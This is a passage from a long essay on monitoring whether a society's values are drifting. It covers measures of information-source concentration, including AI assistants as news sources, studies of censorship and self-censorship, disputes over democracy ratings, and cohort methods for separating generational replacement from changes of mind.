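where *a* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *u* is how fast it updates its picture of the user, and *w* is how fast the user learns from experience. With the default settings of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, the lag is 40 steps. Without the assistant's pull, it would be 20. Like the lock-in model, this one assumes that there are right values to find, here the ones that best fit the circumstances. But each assistant ties its user to her own past, so people could stop responding to the world while remaining as different from one another as ever. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* likewise warns that personalised AI would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

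A manipulator may even want to increase diversity. Suppose that everyone in a country answers 2 on the four-point question about equal rights, and a government that fears a united opposition spends years spreading lies that turn two religious communities against each other. Half the population moves to 1, wanting to strip the other community of its rights, and the other half moves to 4 in self-defence. This manipulation raises the effective number of positions from 1 to 2 and the variance from 0 to 2.25, so both measures show a more diverse society. The government could also raise them without changing anyone's mind if it were able to fill the survey or the internet with fabricated opinions. A monitor therefore has as much reason to investigate a sudden rise in diversity as a sudden fall.

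## Measuring how concentrated information sources are

When people come to agree, a monitor needs to know whether their information came from many places or from one. Asking for their reasons gives a hint, but the monitor can also measure source concentration, the degree to which a population's information comes from few independent origins. Economists' standard index of market concentration works for information too, as long as the monitor counts the right things.

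### Ten outlets or two

To calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), one squares each supplier's percentage share and adds up the results. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. Ten outlets with 10% of the audience's attention each score

10 × 10² = 1,000.

Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce it, which here is ten.

Now suppose that seven of the ten outlets take all their news from one agency. Readers see ten names, but the agency is the origin of 70% of what they read, and the other three outlets supply 10% each. The score by origin is

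70² + 3 × 10² = 5,200,

which is equivalent to fewer than two equal suppliers. The upstream supplier could just as well be an AI model that writes summaries for seven newsrooms.

The result depends heavily on how much the seven outlets rely on the agency. If they report half of their news themselves, the agency's share falls to 35%, each of the seven has a 5% share, and the score is only 1,700. A monitor therefore has to examine what outlets publish as well as who owns them.

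Having fewer independent origins also makes it easier for a government to silence the press. In *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the economist Andrea Prat explains this with a simple model of bribery. An outlet that suppresses a scoop loses readers and prestige, so the government has to compensate every outlet that could have published it, which costs more when there are more independent outlets. If seven outlets depend on one agency for the story, the government can silence all seven by bribing the agency.

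### Prat's attention shares

Regulators usually calculate the HHI separately for each kind of media, which can make a country's news look far less concentrated than it is. Prat (2015), in *Media Power*, cites American scores of 545 for radio, 253 for television and 191 for daily newspapers. At the time, the Department of Justice classed any market below 1,500 as unconcentrated. Yet many Americans got their political news from a few sources, mostly television networks.

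Counting outlets across all media is not enough to measure how concentrated information sources are. The US Federal Communications Commission tried this in 2003 with an index that gave equal weight to every outlet of the same type in a local market. In New York, the *Staten Island Advance* counted as much as *The New York Times*. A court rejected the index, partly for its "irrational assumptions".

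Prat starts with individuals instead. If someone spends half of her news time on one channel, that channel has 50% of her attention. The channel's attention share is the average of this percentage over the whole population, including people who never watch it.

Prat's essay gives the example of a country with 20 million people and two television channels. Each channel has 10 million viewers, so their ratings are identical. The first channel's viewers use no other source, which gives it an attention share of 50%. Of the second channel's viewers, 5 million divide their time equally between it and a newspaper, and 5 million divide theirs between it and three other sources. Its share is

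(5 × 50% + 5 × 25%) / 20 = 18.75%.

The first channel is much better placed to mislead its viewers, because they hear nothing that might contradict it.

An attention share can be converted into a rough measure of political power. Suppose that everyone believes one of the sources they follow, chosen in proportion to their attention. A source with attention share *a* can then deliver a fraction *a* of the votes to its favoured candidate, while everyone else votes as they would have done after honest reporting. If the rival leads among these other voters by a margin *d*, the source can produce a tie when

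*d* = *a* / (1 − *a*).

Prat estimated that Rupert Murdoch's News Corp, with a share of 18%, could have overturned a lead of about 22 points in 2012. This is an upper bound because it assumes that an owner cares only about winning and that nobody sees through the bias or switches to another source. When Prat used evidence on how far Fox News and newspapers had swayed voters, the estimated effects were about a tenth as large.

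To calculate attention shares, a monitor needs a survey that covers all of a person's sources. Prat and Patrick Kennedy used a 2017 survey of more than 72,000 people in 36 countries. The survey did not ask how long people spent on each source, so Prat and Kennedy had to assume that each person spent equal time on each source they used. They found that older people, people on low incomes and people who had not gone to college used fewer sources. A national average can therefore hide a large group that relies on one channel.

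### What existing monitors cover

The most comprehensive European effort is the *Media Pluralism Monitor*, which the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom (CMPF) runs with EU co-funding. It combines about 200 variables into 20 indicators, which cover markets, political independence, social inclusion and legal protection for journalists. Two indicators measure concentration. One covers media companies and uses the audience and revenue shares of the four largest groups. The other covers the online platforms through which people reach the news, and recently began to include AI-based news aggregators.

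CMPF (2026) rates both indicators as very high risk across the EU. The previous edition, CMPF (2025), rated the concentration of media companies as a very high risk in twenty countries and a high risk in the other seven. A country also scores worse if it has no special rules for media mergers, and the researchers treat missing data as a risk. A rating could therefore improve because a government published better statistics, even if people's information sources stayed the same.

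The Monitor's summary scores can also hide concentration. Germany's overall risk was 30% in 2026, the second lowest in the EU according to Lusa (2026), but its risk for digital markets was 62% in 2025, the lowest of any member state.

Regulators have not always acted on measurements of concentration. Belgian authorities recognised that if the publisher Rossel bought its rival IPM, Rossel would own, alone or jointly, every French-language daily newspaper printed in the country. The competition authority still approved the purchase, with what CMPF calls light conditions.

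Measures of ownership and audience also miss much of what happens when people get their news from an AI assistant. The assistant may use a newspaper's reporting without naming the paper, or leave the paper out altogether. Media and Journalism Research Center's *Study Launched* (2026) describes a framework by Marius Dragomir that would record which sources automated answers cite, which publishers have licensing deals with AI companies, and whose infrastructure the answers depend on. Dragomir has specified the data this would require in seven countries, including the United States, India and Brazil.

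### How many people get news from AI assistants

In 2026, 10% of people used AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% in 2025, according to Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which draws on surveys in dozens of countries. Use was highest in the youngest age group, at 17%, and lowest in the oldest, at 5%. Press Gazette (2026) notes that weekly use was not rising in Britain or the United States. Only 1% of people called AI their main source of news.

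By Prat's measure, if the 10% who use chatbots get a fifth of their news from them, all chatbots together have an attention share of 2%. But the survey covered only standalone chatbots, so it missed AI summaries above search results and articles that journalists wrote with AI.

The survey also leaves out requests for advice, such as whether to move a parent into a care home, which are more likely to affect values than questions about news. Use of generative AI for any purpose is much more common than use for news. The Reuters Institute reports that weekly use in six countries rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025.

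People who get news from a chatbot often don't read the original source. In 27 countries, 9% of people used chatbots for news, but only 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source. The other users mostly learn only what the chatbot includes from its newspaper sources.

A few companies, including OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini), supply the best-known assistants. Three companies with equal shares would give a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) of about 3,300. MLex (2026) reports that Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, warned in June 2026 that economic, technological and informational power were gathering in the same few hands and that AI was speeding this up. Companies can also control which assistants people encounter. That month, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore rival assistants' free access to WhatsApp, according to Agence Europe's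 *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform*. Meta said it would appeal.

### Whether different assistants count as different sources

If assistants from different companies give much the same answers, switching between them adds little variety. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) suggests that we should expect similar answers because companies train their models on overlapping collections of web pages, use similar designs, and adjust the finished models in similar ways.

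Researchers usually measure similarity by converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content. They then calculate the cosine similarity of two lists, which is 1 if the lists, treated as vectors, point in exactly the same direction. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared answers to open-ended requests and found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models.

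These numbers are hard to interpret without a comparison. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers to the same request that expressed clearly different ideas. Much of the apparent agreement therefore comes from answering the same question, but some of it is real. Pairs of answers in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river, although time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Changing the prompt reliably produced more variety, so users can get a range of answers by asking for one.

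Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, compared models with people by giving 23 models 390 requests in 13 languages that volunteers had already answered. Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, answers from two different models 0.750, and answers from two people 0.657. Answers from different models were more similar than answers from different people in every language except Basque. But the models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers'. Davey and colleagues showed that length did not explain the similarity within one model, but they did not check whether it explained the similarity between models. They also tested only models that anyone can download, not the most popular commercial assistants.

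Models can be similar in this way without sharing values, because two essays can cover the same points and reach opposite conclusions. Kim and colleagues counted the distinct arguments in essays, which is closer to what a monitor needs to know, and they also found the models far more alike than people. The evidence suggests counting several assistants as more than one source, but as fewer sources than there are assistants.

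### An influence nobody intended

A common source can change opinions even if nobody is trying to. Most experiments on AI persuasion tell a model to change people's minds, but Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, also tested ordinary factual summaries. They randomly assigned 1,912 Americans to read about two events, the 1919 Seattle general strike and student protests in 1968 for more teaching about ethnic minorities. Some read Wikipedia's account. Others read summaries that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote either with its default framing or with instructions to take a liberal or conservative perspective. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then gave opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

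On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), Wikipedia's readers averaged 3.47 and readers of the default AI summaries 3.57. Readers of the deliberately liberal summaries averaged 3.67, and readers of the deliberately conservative ones 3.36. The default effect is small, and it was not significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives when the researchers analyzed each group separately. They measured opinions only right after a single session. AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias*, a press release about the study, suggests that the effect could compound with frequent use, but the experiment did not test this.

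Wikipedia is not a neutral standard either, so the result shows that the two sources influence readers differently, not that the AI misled anyone. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports two earlier experiments in which people remembered more facts from AI summaries than from Wikipedia articles or experts' blog posts.

Concentration determines how far such small biases add up. Suppose that each source moves its readers by about 0.1 points, in a direction unrelated to the other sources. Some of the shifts cancel out, and the typical shift in the population's average opinion is

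0.1 × √(HHI / 10,000).

With ten independent outlets, the typical bias left after averaging is about 0.03 points. If seven of them rely on one agency, it is 0.07, and with a single source it is the full 0.1. Biases that all point the same way do not cancel, however many companies supply the assistants, so similarity between models matters as much as the number of suppliers.

### Sources that people could use but don't

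Access to more sources does not help if people ignore them. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, studied about 1,800 university students in Beijing from late 2015 to April 2017. They gave a random group of them 18 months of free access to a service that bypasses China's internet censorship. Nearly half never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites.

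Another group received the same access plus four months of encouragement. They received newsletters about foreign news sites for two months, and the next two months included four quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer found on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*. These students kept reading after the payments stopped. Around the fiftieth anniversary of the Cultural Revolution, they spent about 9 minutes on the newspaper's site, compared with 2 minutes for students given only access, according to the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019). They became more sceptical of the government and more pessimistic about the economy, and about 23% of the newly exposed students later paid to keep their access.

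Fear does not seem to explain the students' initial lack of interest, since a few dollars would hardly overcome fear. Chen and Yang think the students had underestimated what foreign news was worth to them. They also did not avoid it out of trust in the authorities, since about 69% said before the experiment that they distrusted the central government, and a list experiment gave almost the same figure. The students attended elite universities, so other people might respond differently.

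A monitor that counted available sources would have recorded a large gain in diversity on the day the students received free access, even though they would hardly have changed how they divided their attention among sources. Some information spread to others, but slowly. When a student who read foreign news knew about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it.

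### Exposure is not corruption

High concentration shows that many people are exposed to a common influence, but not that the influence is corrupting their values. The BBC has one of the largest attention shares in Britain. When the competition authority reviewed Murdoch's attempt to take full control of the broadcaster Sky, it noted that the BBC's funding and governance require it to be impartial. Low concentration does not rule out corruption either. A hundred separately owned radio stations of equal size would have an HHI of only 100, even if they all spread the same lies about a minority.

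The measure is most useful for deciding which sources to investigate. A monitor can identify the original sources with the largest shares of attention, then check who benefits from what they publish and whether their audiences also see other views. The monitor has to repeat these checks, because a dominant source can change owners, or an AI company can retrain its model, without any change in its share of attention.

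## Reading the treatment of dissent

Independent sources do little good if people are afraid to repeat what they learn from them, so a monitor also has to look at how a society treats dissent. The phrase "sanctioned dissent" is ambiguous, because "sanction" can mean punish or allow, so a reported rise in sanctioned dissent could describe a crackdown or a loosening of restrictions. A monitor needs to measure punished and permitted dissent separately, and both are easy to misread.

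### Why the freest and most frightened societies look alike

The number of people punished for dissent is a product of three quantities:

punishments = people who disagree × share who speak out × risk of punishment for speaking.

Suppose that in each of three countries a million people disagree with the prevailing values.

| Country | People who speak out | Risk of punishment | Punishments |
|---|---|---|---|
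| Free | 900,000 | 0.01% | 90 |
| Repressive | 200,000 | 5% | 10,000 |
| Terrified | 100 | 80% | 80 |

The free country and the terrified one have almost the same number of punishments for dissent. The repressive country has over a hundred times as many because many of its people still speak out. If it became like the terrified country over ten years, punishments would fall by more than 99%, and anyone who looked only at the count would wrongly conclude that conditions had greatly improved.

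Dividing punishments by the number of people who spoke gives the risk of speaking out, which separates the three countries. But if only 100 people criticise a government, the others may be afraid, or propaganda may have convinced them. A monitor therefore has to estimate how many people privately disagree, for example with list experiments, as well as how many say so and what happens to them.

Real counts are just as hard to interpret. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng use figures from the Committee to Protect Journalists, which records attacks on the press. The number of journalists in jail worldwide has risen since about 2000, while the number murdered has fallen since about 2008. Dictators may have softened their methods, or more of them may control courts that can jail journalists for them. Recent arrests may also be easier to discover. And fewer murders could mean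 that fewer journalists dare to investigate dangerous subjects.

### How many people keep quiet

Researchers can ask people whether they hold back. In 1954, during the American campaign against suspected Communists, Samuel Stouffer asked a national sample whether they felt as free to speak their minds as they used to, and 13% said they felt less free. When James Gibson and Joseph Sutherland repeated the question in 2020, 46% did. *Reluctance to Speak Your Mind* (Gibson 2025) reports a July 2022 survey in which about six in ten white Americans and fewer than half of black Americans felt less free. It also cites German surveys in which the share who felt able to express their political opinions freely fell from 83% in 1971 to 45% in 2021.

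To answer Stouffer's question, people have to compare the present with an unspecified past, which they may remember badly. Someone who has lived under a dictatorship all her life could truthfully answer that she is as free as ever. Gibson therefore also compared answers about five particular settings, such as talking to relatives or co-workers. In 1987, 72.0% of Americans felt free to express themselves in all five. In 2022, 23.5% did, and 45.3% were at least slightly reluctant to share their political views with their immediate family. The wording changed between the surveys, and the 2022 figures count even slight worry, which may explain some of the gap.

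A national total can also hide a change in who keeps quiet. In 1987, 23.1% of black Americans and 12.8% of white Americans feared voicing their views around co-workers. By 2022 the figures were 43.9% and 57.3%, so the order had reversed. Self-censorship also differed by education, at 27% among people without a high-school diploma and 45% among those with at least some college education, according to WashU's *Free speech?*, a university summary of the 2020 research.

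*Keeping Your Mouth Shut* (2023), Gibson and Sutherland's article on the 2020 survey, suggests that people who censor themselves mainly fear losing the company of friends, family and neighbours. Most of them are probably not afraid of the police. Self-censorship has risen alongside hostility between supporters of the two main parties, but more hostile individuals are no more likely to censor themselves. Gibson thinks self-censorship depends on how polarised a person's surroundings are, which these surveys did not measure.

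Low self-censorship is not always a good sign. As Gibson points out, people in a completely homogeneous community have no reason to hide their views, because everyone shares them. A population that propaganda had thoroughly converted would therefore score as well as a free one. Very frightened people may also deny that they censor themselves, as the Chinese list experiments on fear of protesting suggested.

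### What Chinese censors removed and what they left

Records of censorship don't depend on what people will admit. Researchers who copy posts before censors can remove any can count how many people spoke and how many of them were silenced.

King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, tracked which posts were deleted from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011. Censors worked largely by hand and made most of their deletions within a day, so software could download posts before they were deleted and check later which were gone. About 13% of the posts had been deleted.

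The researchers wanted to know whether the censors were suppressing criticism or preventing people from acting together. They found 87 sudden bursts of discussion and identified the event behind each. When the event involved protest or other collective action, the share of posts that censors deleted was on average 27 percentage points higher during the burst than at other times. For bursts about government policy it was 1 point lower, and for other news 4 points lower.

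King and colleagues then compared posts that criticised the state with posts that supported it. On three collective-action events, including the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei, censors deleted about 80% of both kinds. On three sensitive policy topics, including the one-child policy, they deleted about 10% of both. They left up a blogger's post that accused a named city government of greed, injustice and contempt for life. They removed another that praised the government's work on housing demolition and condemned a man who had set off bombs in Fuzhou over the issue. They even removed a rumour that salt protects against radiation, which had nothing to do with the state but had sent crowds to the shops. Criticism of the censors was the only kind of political criticism they consistently deleted.

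King and colleagues describe the Chinese people as "individually free but collectively in chains". Counting critical posts would have shown that the government permitted a great deal of dissent. Such criticism may even help a government stay in power by showing it which policies and local officials people dislike.

The method misses posts that people were too afraid to write, posts that automatic filters blocked, and the arrests of bloggers. King and colleagues expect violence, threats and the resulting self-censorship to be the most important of these omissions. *Dilemma of Criticism* cites other research that supports a different explanation, concluding that the party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. The data come from 2011, before Xi Jinping became party leader, so they are a poor guide to what censors delete now.

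### When stricter monitors hide an improvement

People decide which acts count as repression, and their standard can change. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argues that such a change has distorted the data on political imprisonment, torture, killings and disappearances. Researchers usually score countries on these abuses using annual reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department. The average scores had barely changed in 35 years.

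Fariss thinks conditions improved while monitors became stricter, looking harder and in more places and classifying more acts as abuse. Guatemalan state agents often made opponents disappear in the 1960s and 1970s, but Amnesty, which at first concentrated on political prisoners, did not document this until 1976. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights said it might in future classify as torture some acts it had previously called inhuman and degrading treatment. If the number of torture victims in a country falls from 1,000 to 500 while the share that monitors discover rises from 20% to 50%, recorded cases rise from 200 to 250.

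To correct for this, Fariss used records of extreme events such as genocides and mass killings, which researchers revise whenever new evidence about the past appears. His statistical model therefore holds the standard behind these records constant and lets the standard behind the annual reports vary. By its estimates, respect for human rights has improved. Cingranelli and Filippov disputed both the improvement and the change in standards, and Fariss replied that they had provided little evidence.

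The correction is less certain for milder repression. The model estimates a single level of repression for each country and year, but a government might stop massacring its opponents and start jailing its critics. Records of massacres would show that the killing had stopped but not that the jailing had begun.

### The dispute over expert ratings

Experts can judge what would happen to a critic even in a country where nobody dares to criticise. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, has about 4,200 country experts who rate things such as censorship, harassment of journalists, and academic and cultural freedom. Typically five to ten experts rate each item, and V-Dem uses a statistical model to adjust for differences in how harshly they rate.

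V-Dem's scores show a modest worldwide decline in democracy during the decade to 2021. Little and Meng doubt that the scores prove a real decline. They collected indicators that require little judgement, mostly about elections, and found hardly any deterioration. Ruling parties were losing about as often as they had since the late 1990s, and attempts to evade term limits showed no clear trend. They suggest that growing news coverage of threats to democracy may have led V-Dem's experts to score more harshly. Because V-Dem's model assumes that each expert's standards stay constant, it would record harsher scoring as a real decline. Little and Meng accept that leaders may have switched to subtler methods, but if so, they expect those leaders would be winning more elections.

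Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues defend V-Dem in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They argue that if experts' gloomy mood were lowering the scores, scores should fall fairly evenly everywhere. Between 2012 and 2022 they fell clearly in 32 countries, rose clearly in 11 and did not change significantly in more than 100. Gloomier experts might also have lowered their own earlier ratings, but fewer than 1.4% changed any, and those changes were not consistently downward. Knutsen and colleagues also argue that an objective measure can still be a bad one. Everyone could agree on which countries have "democratic" in their names, but that measure would count North Korea as a democracy. They concede, however, that their model probably could not correct for all of a country's experts becoming stricter together.

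Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested the effect of pessimism on 334 V-Dem experts. They asked a random half about global democracy first and the other half about their own country first. The first group rated their own country's democratic trend at 0.31 on average and the second at 0.35, on a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial increase), a difference that chance could explain. Starting with the global question did make experts gloomier about their country's restaurants, by 0.08. Marquardt and colleagues infer that experts can keep a general mood out of judgements about their own subject.

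That inference is stronger than the data support. The margin of error for democracy, from −0.11 to 0.02, includes an effect as large as the one for restaurants. Also, 88% of the experts already believed that global democracy had declined, so a reminder could hardly have made them much more pessimistic. Pessimists had also lowered their V-Dem ratings slightly more than optimists had. This largely pessimistic group lowered its ratings by about 3% of the scale, and Marquardt and colleagues estimate that an equally optimistic group would have raised them by about 4%. That gap is small, but it matters because the disputed decline is also small. The gap doesn't show that pessimism caused the lower ratings, because experts who see real decline in the country they know best have reason to be pessimistic.

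The disagreement is partly about how to describe a very small change. In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues used observable facts to estimate what experts' scores would be. Little and Meng note in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that the resulting trend is almost identical to their own, yet Weitzel and colleagues present it as evidence of decline.

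The objective data settle very little about dissent. Little and Meng concede that substantial decline might appear if they had more data on civil liberties, and their only figures on the treatment of critics are the ambiguous counts of journalists. Rulers could keep losing elections at the usual rate while critics grew more afraid. The V-Dem ratings that fell most often included those on free expression, censorship and the repression of civil society. But these ratings are hard to check too, and Marquardt and colleagues list the one on academic and cultural freedom among the vaguest. V-Dem now asks new experts to rate selected dates back to 1900, which should make them less likely to judge recent years by the current mood.

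The problem has become more pressing. The Preamble's *The Chart That Made My Stomach Drop* reports that, according to V-Dem's 2026 data, American democracy declined in 2025 at the fastest rate in its history. Many V-Dem experts live in the United States, and Little and Meng had already warned that alarm about events at home could affect how such experts rate other countries.

### Which dissent helps a society correct its values

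A society can correct its values if people who object to a prevailing value can reach those who hold it and persuade some of them. Much dissent doesn't challenge those values. For example, a slave-owning country might let newspapers freely report that overseers steal and officials take bribes, while its police break up every meeting about freeing the slaves. A monitor therefore needs to check whether people can attack the values themselves as well as the officials who apply them.

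It also matters whether critics can find one another. In Kuran's model, most people speak only after enough others have spoken, so a million isolated dissenters may all stay silent. The freedom to meet and organise is therefore more informative than the number of complaints, and Chinese censors worked hardest to deny it. Whether people can criticise censorship also deserves separate attention, because people who cannot discuss what the censors remove are unlikely to learn which other objections they are missing.

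Laws and police records show only part of how a society treats dissent. Gibson worries that when people with a minority view keep quiet, the view loses its chance to become the majority's. Political scientists call this process a spiral of silence, because each person who stops speaking makes the view look rarer and the next person more reluctant to voice it. Gibson points out in *Americans Are Self-Censoring at Record Rates* that social disapproval can start the process even without an oppressive government.

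Some silence may instead be a by-product of moral progress. Anyone who would like to bring back slavery today probably keeps quiet about it, and few people mind. Gibson and Sutherland admit, in an extract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Keeping Your Mouth Shut*, that they cannot tell whether the speech Americans withhold is good or bad. But in a society with corrupted values, respectable people may find the most needed objections shameful, and a monitor that ignored the silencing of shameful opinions would miss them. It could instead track a fixed list of moral positions, including some that its own staff find repugnant, and record how many people privately hold each one, how many say so and what penalties they face for it.

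## Finding attitude shifts that known causes do not explain

Support for a moral position usually rises or falls for ordinary reasons. Old people die and younger people with different views reach adulthood, more people go to university, or a recession changes what people worry about. An unexplained shift is the part of a change left after an analyst subtracts the effects of causes like these. It could be the result of manipulation or of anything else the analyst failed to consider.

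### Replacement and changes of mind

If support for a position rises by 20 points in 20 years, people of every age may have changed their minds, or nobody may have, with supporters replacing opponents as older generations died. A repeated survey can help distinguish these explanations even if it questions new people each time, because an analyst can follow a cohort, meaning everyone born in the same year or period.

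In 1989 Glenn Firebaugh described a simple way to do this, which is to fit one equation to all the answers:

support = *a* + *b* × survey year + *c* × birth year.

Here *b* is how much support changes each year among people born at the same time, and *c* is how much it differs between people born one year apart. Then

change within cohorts = *b* × years between the surveys

change from replacement = *c* × rise in the average birth year.

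Suppose *b* is 0.6 points and *c* is 0.5 points. The average adult in the first survey was born in 1954 and the average adult in the second was born in 1970, only 16 years later because people are living longer. Change within cohorts is 0.6 × 20 = 12 points and replacement is 0.5 × 16 = 8 points, so replacement accounts for 40% of the rise.

The split is imperfect. A person's age is the survey year minus her birth year, so the equation cannot separately estimate the effect of growing older. If young adults are tolerant only because they are young, the analyst will mistake some of their tolerance for a lasting difference between generations. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, use Firebaugh's method and acknowledge that both components include some effect of ageing.

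### How much adults change

For most attitudes, cohort replacement matters more. Vaisey and Lizardo (2016), in *Cultural Fragmentation or Acquired Dispositions?*, analysed 164 questions from the General Social Survey between 1972 and 2014. After allowing for age, a person's birth year generally predicted their answer better than the year they were interviewed, especially on questions about values and morality. In the slides *Cohorts and Cultural Change* (2023), Vaisey attributes about 85% of the change in attitudes to interracial marriage to replacement.

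Panel surveys test this more directly. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used 183 items from General Social Survey panels that interviewed people three times, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. If people really change their minds, their second answer should predict their third better than their first does. If they only waver around a settled view, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well. The equation is

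expected third answer = *α* + *φβ* × second answer + (1 − *φ*)*β* × first answer,

where *β* measures how consistent people are overall and *φ* is the weight on the more recent answer. A *φ* of 0.5 means settled views, and a *φ* near 1 means that changes last. Most items came out between 0.5 and 0.6, and about 40% showed no evidence of lasting change at all.

One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 gave a different answer the second time. If all 257 were wavering, about half, or 129, would have repeated the new answer the third time, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. The number who changed their minds lastingly is probably nearer 37, still under 2%, because the figure of 129 assumes that nobody did.

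Vaisey and Kiley followed up with a different statistical method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021). They analysed each panel separately, which gave 536 sets of answers. A model of settled views fitted better in 71% of the sets and a model of lasting change fitted better in 16%. The rest were inconclusive.

Four years is a short time, though. If 1% of adults permanently changed their minds every two years, all in the same direction, a fifth of the population would have changed after 40 years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) notes that studies that follow the same people for longer do find changes after major life events. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes the dispute to researchers asking whether people change instead of how much. Across 609 items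 from seven surveys in five countries, it finds that personal change is common but generally small.

This makes a rapid change of mind among adults unusual enough to investigate. But *φ* can miss such a change because, as Kiley and Vaisey warn, a shock that moves everyone the same way is absorbed into *α*, the constant in their equation. Propaganda that made every citizen slightly more hostile to a minority would leave *φ* unchanged, so a monitor also has to track the average answer.

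### Forecasting the attitude and testing what remains

To find an unexplained shift, an analyst starts with surveys from before the suspected influence. She estimates how the attitude varied with birth year, education and other characteristics, then applies those estimates to the present population. If graduates were 10 points more supportive than other people, and their share of the population has since grown from 20% to 40%, that growth should have raised overall support by 2 points. She also estimates how the attitude responded to past recessions, wars and changes of government, and adds the effects of any such events since then.

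She then subtracts the forecast from the survey results. If the forecast is good, the remainder should hover around zero. To test for a break at a given date, she fits one line to the remainder before that date and another after it, then checks whether the two lines fit better than a single line by more than chance would allow. She needs a stricter threshold if she chose the date after looking at the data, because some date will look like a turning point in any noisy series.

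In *Communism, Conformity, Cohorts, and Categories*, Davis compared Stouffer's 1954 survey with surveys from 1972 and 1973 and found that tolerance of Communists and atheists had risen by about 23 points on average. Davis attributed about 4 points to the better education of newer cohorts and about 5 to cohort replacement itself, leaving about 14 unexplained. The campaign against suspected Communists had faded between the surveys, so much of the unexplained shift may have been a recovery from fear.

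An analysis that leaves out an event can show an unexplained shift in attitudes even when values have not changed. Of all the items in the panels that Kiley and Vaisey used, confidence in the executive branch showed the strongest signs of lasting change. Those signs were strong only in the panel where a new president took office between the first and second interviews, so people were judging a different administration.

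### Same-sex marriage in the United States

Between 1988 and 2022, the share of Americans who agreed that same-sex couples should have the right to marry rose from 11.8% to 67.5%. *An Addendum about unintentional GSS wording changes* (Rosenfeld, 2023) calculates an average rise of 1.67 points a year, compared with 0.34 points for a typical attitude among 504 in the General Social Survey. *Moving a Mountain* (Rosenfeld, 2017) found that 95% of attitudes moved by less than 0.97 points a year. A monitor that investigated the fastest-moving 5% would therefore have picked out support for same-sex marriage on speed alone.

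From 2006 to 2018, the survey's staff accidentally left the word "should" out of the question, so it asked whether couples *have* the right to marry. After the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015, an opponent could truthfully agree. Agreement fell from 67.6% in 2018 to 64.4% in 2021, when the question included "should" again. But the pandemic had also forced the survey to replace most face-to-face interviews, so nobody can tell how much of the fall either change caused.

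The sociologist Dawn Baunach, cited by Rosenfeld, estimates that replacement explains less than half of the rise in support for same-sex marriage. Kranjac and Wagmiller studied a longer series of answers to a question about whether sex between two adults of the same sex is wrong. The share answering "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. They attribute 37% of the rise to replacement and 58% to change within cohorts. Their linear equation leaves the other 5% unexplained. Education, religious attendance, political views and similar characteristics explain nearly half of the replacement effect.

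| Period | Points from replacement | Points from change within cohorts |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | +4.8 | −4.6 |
| 1991–2002 | +4.9 | +9.6 |
| 2002–2018 | +8.2 | +21.0 |

An analyst in 1991 would have seen two trends that cancelled out. Newer cohorts were more accepting, but each cohort was becoming less accepting over time. If she had projected both trends forward, she would have forecast almost no change by 2002. The two components actually added up to 14.5 points, and her forecast would have explained almost none of that change.

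An observer could have noticed the shift before 2002. The share of Americans who called gay sex "always wrong" fell from 77.4% in 1991 to 66.1% in 1993. Rosenfeld shows that the Silent Generation, the Baby Boomers and Generation X, whose average ages were then about 60, 40 and 20, all began to soften at roughly the same time, which the replacement of older generations by younger ones cannot explain.

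Rosenfeld gives most attention to two explanations. The first is that Bill Clinton spoke up for gay people during his 1992 presidential campaign, after American political leaders had almost always condemned or ignored them. The timing fits, but the survey did not ask the question in 1992, so anything else that happened between the 1991 and 1993 surveys would fit too.

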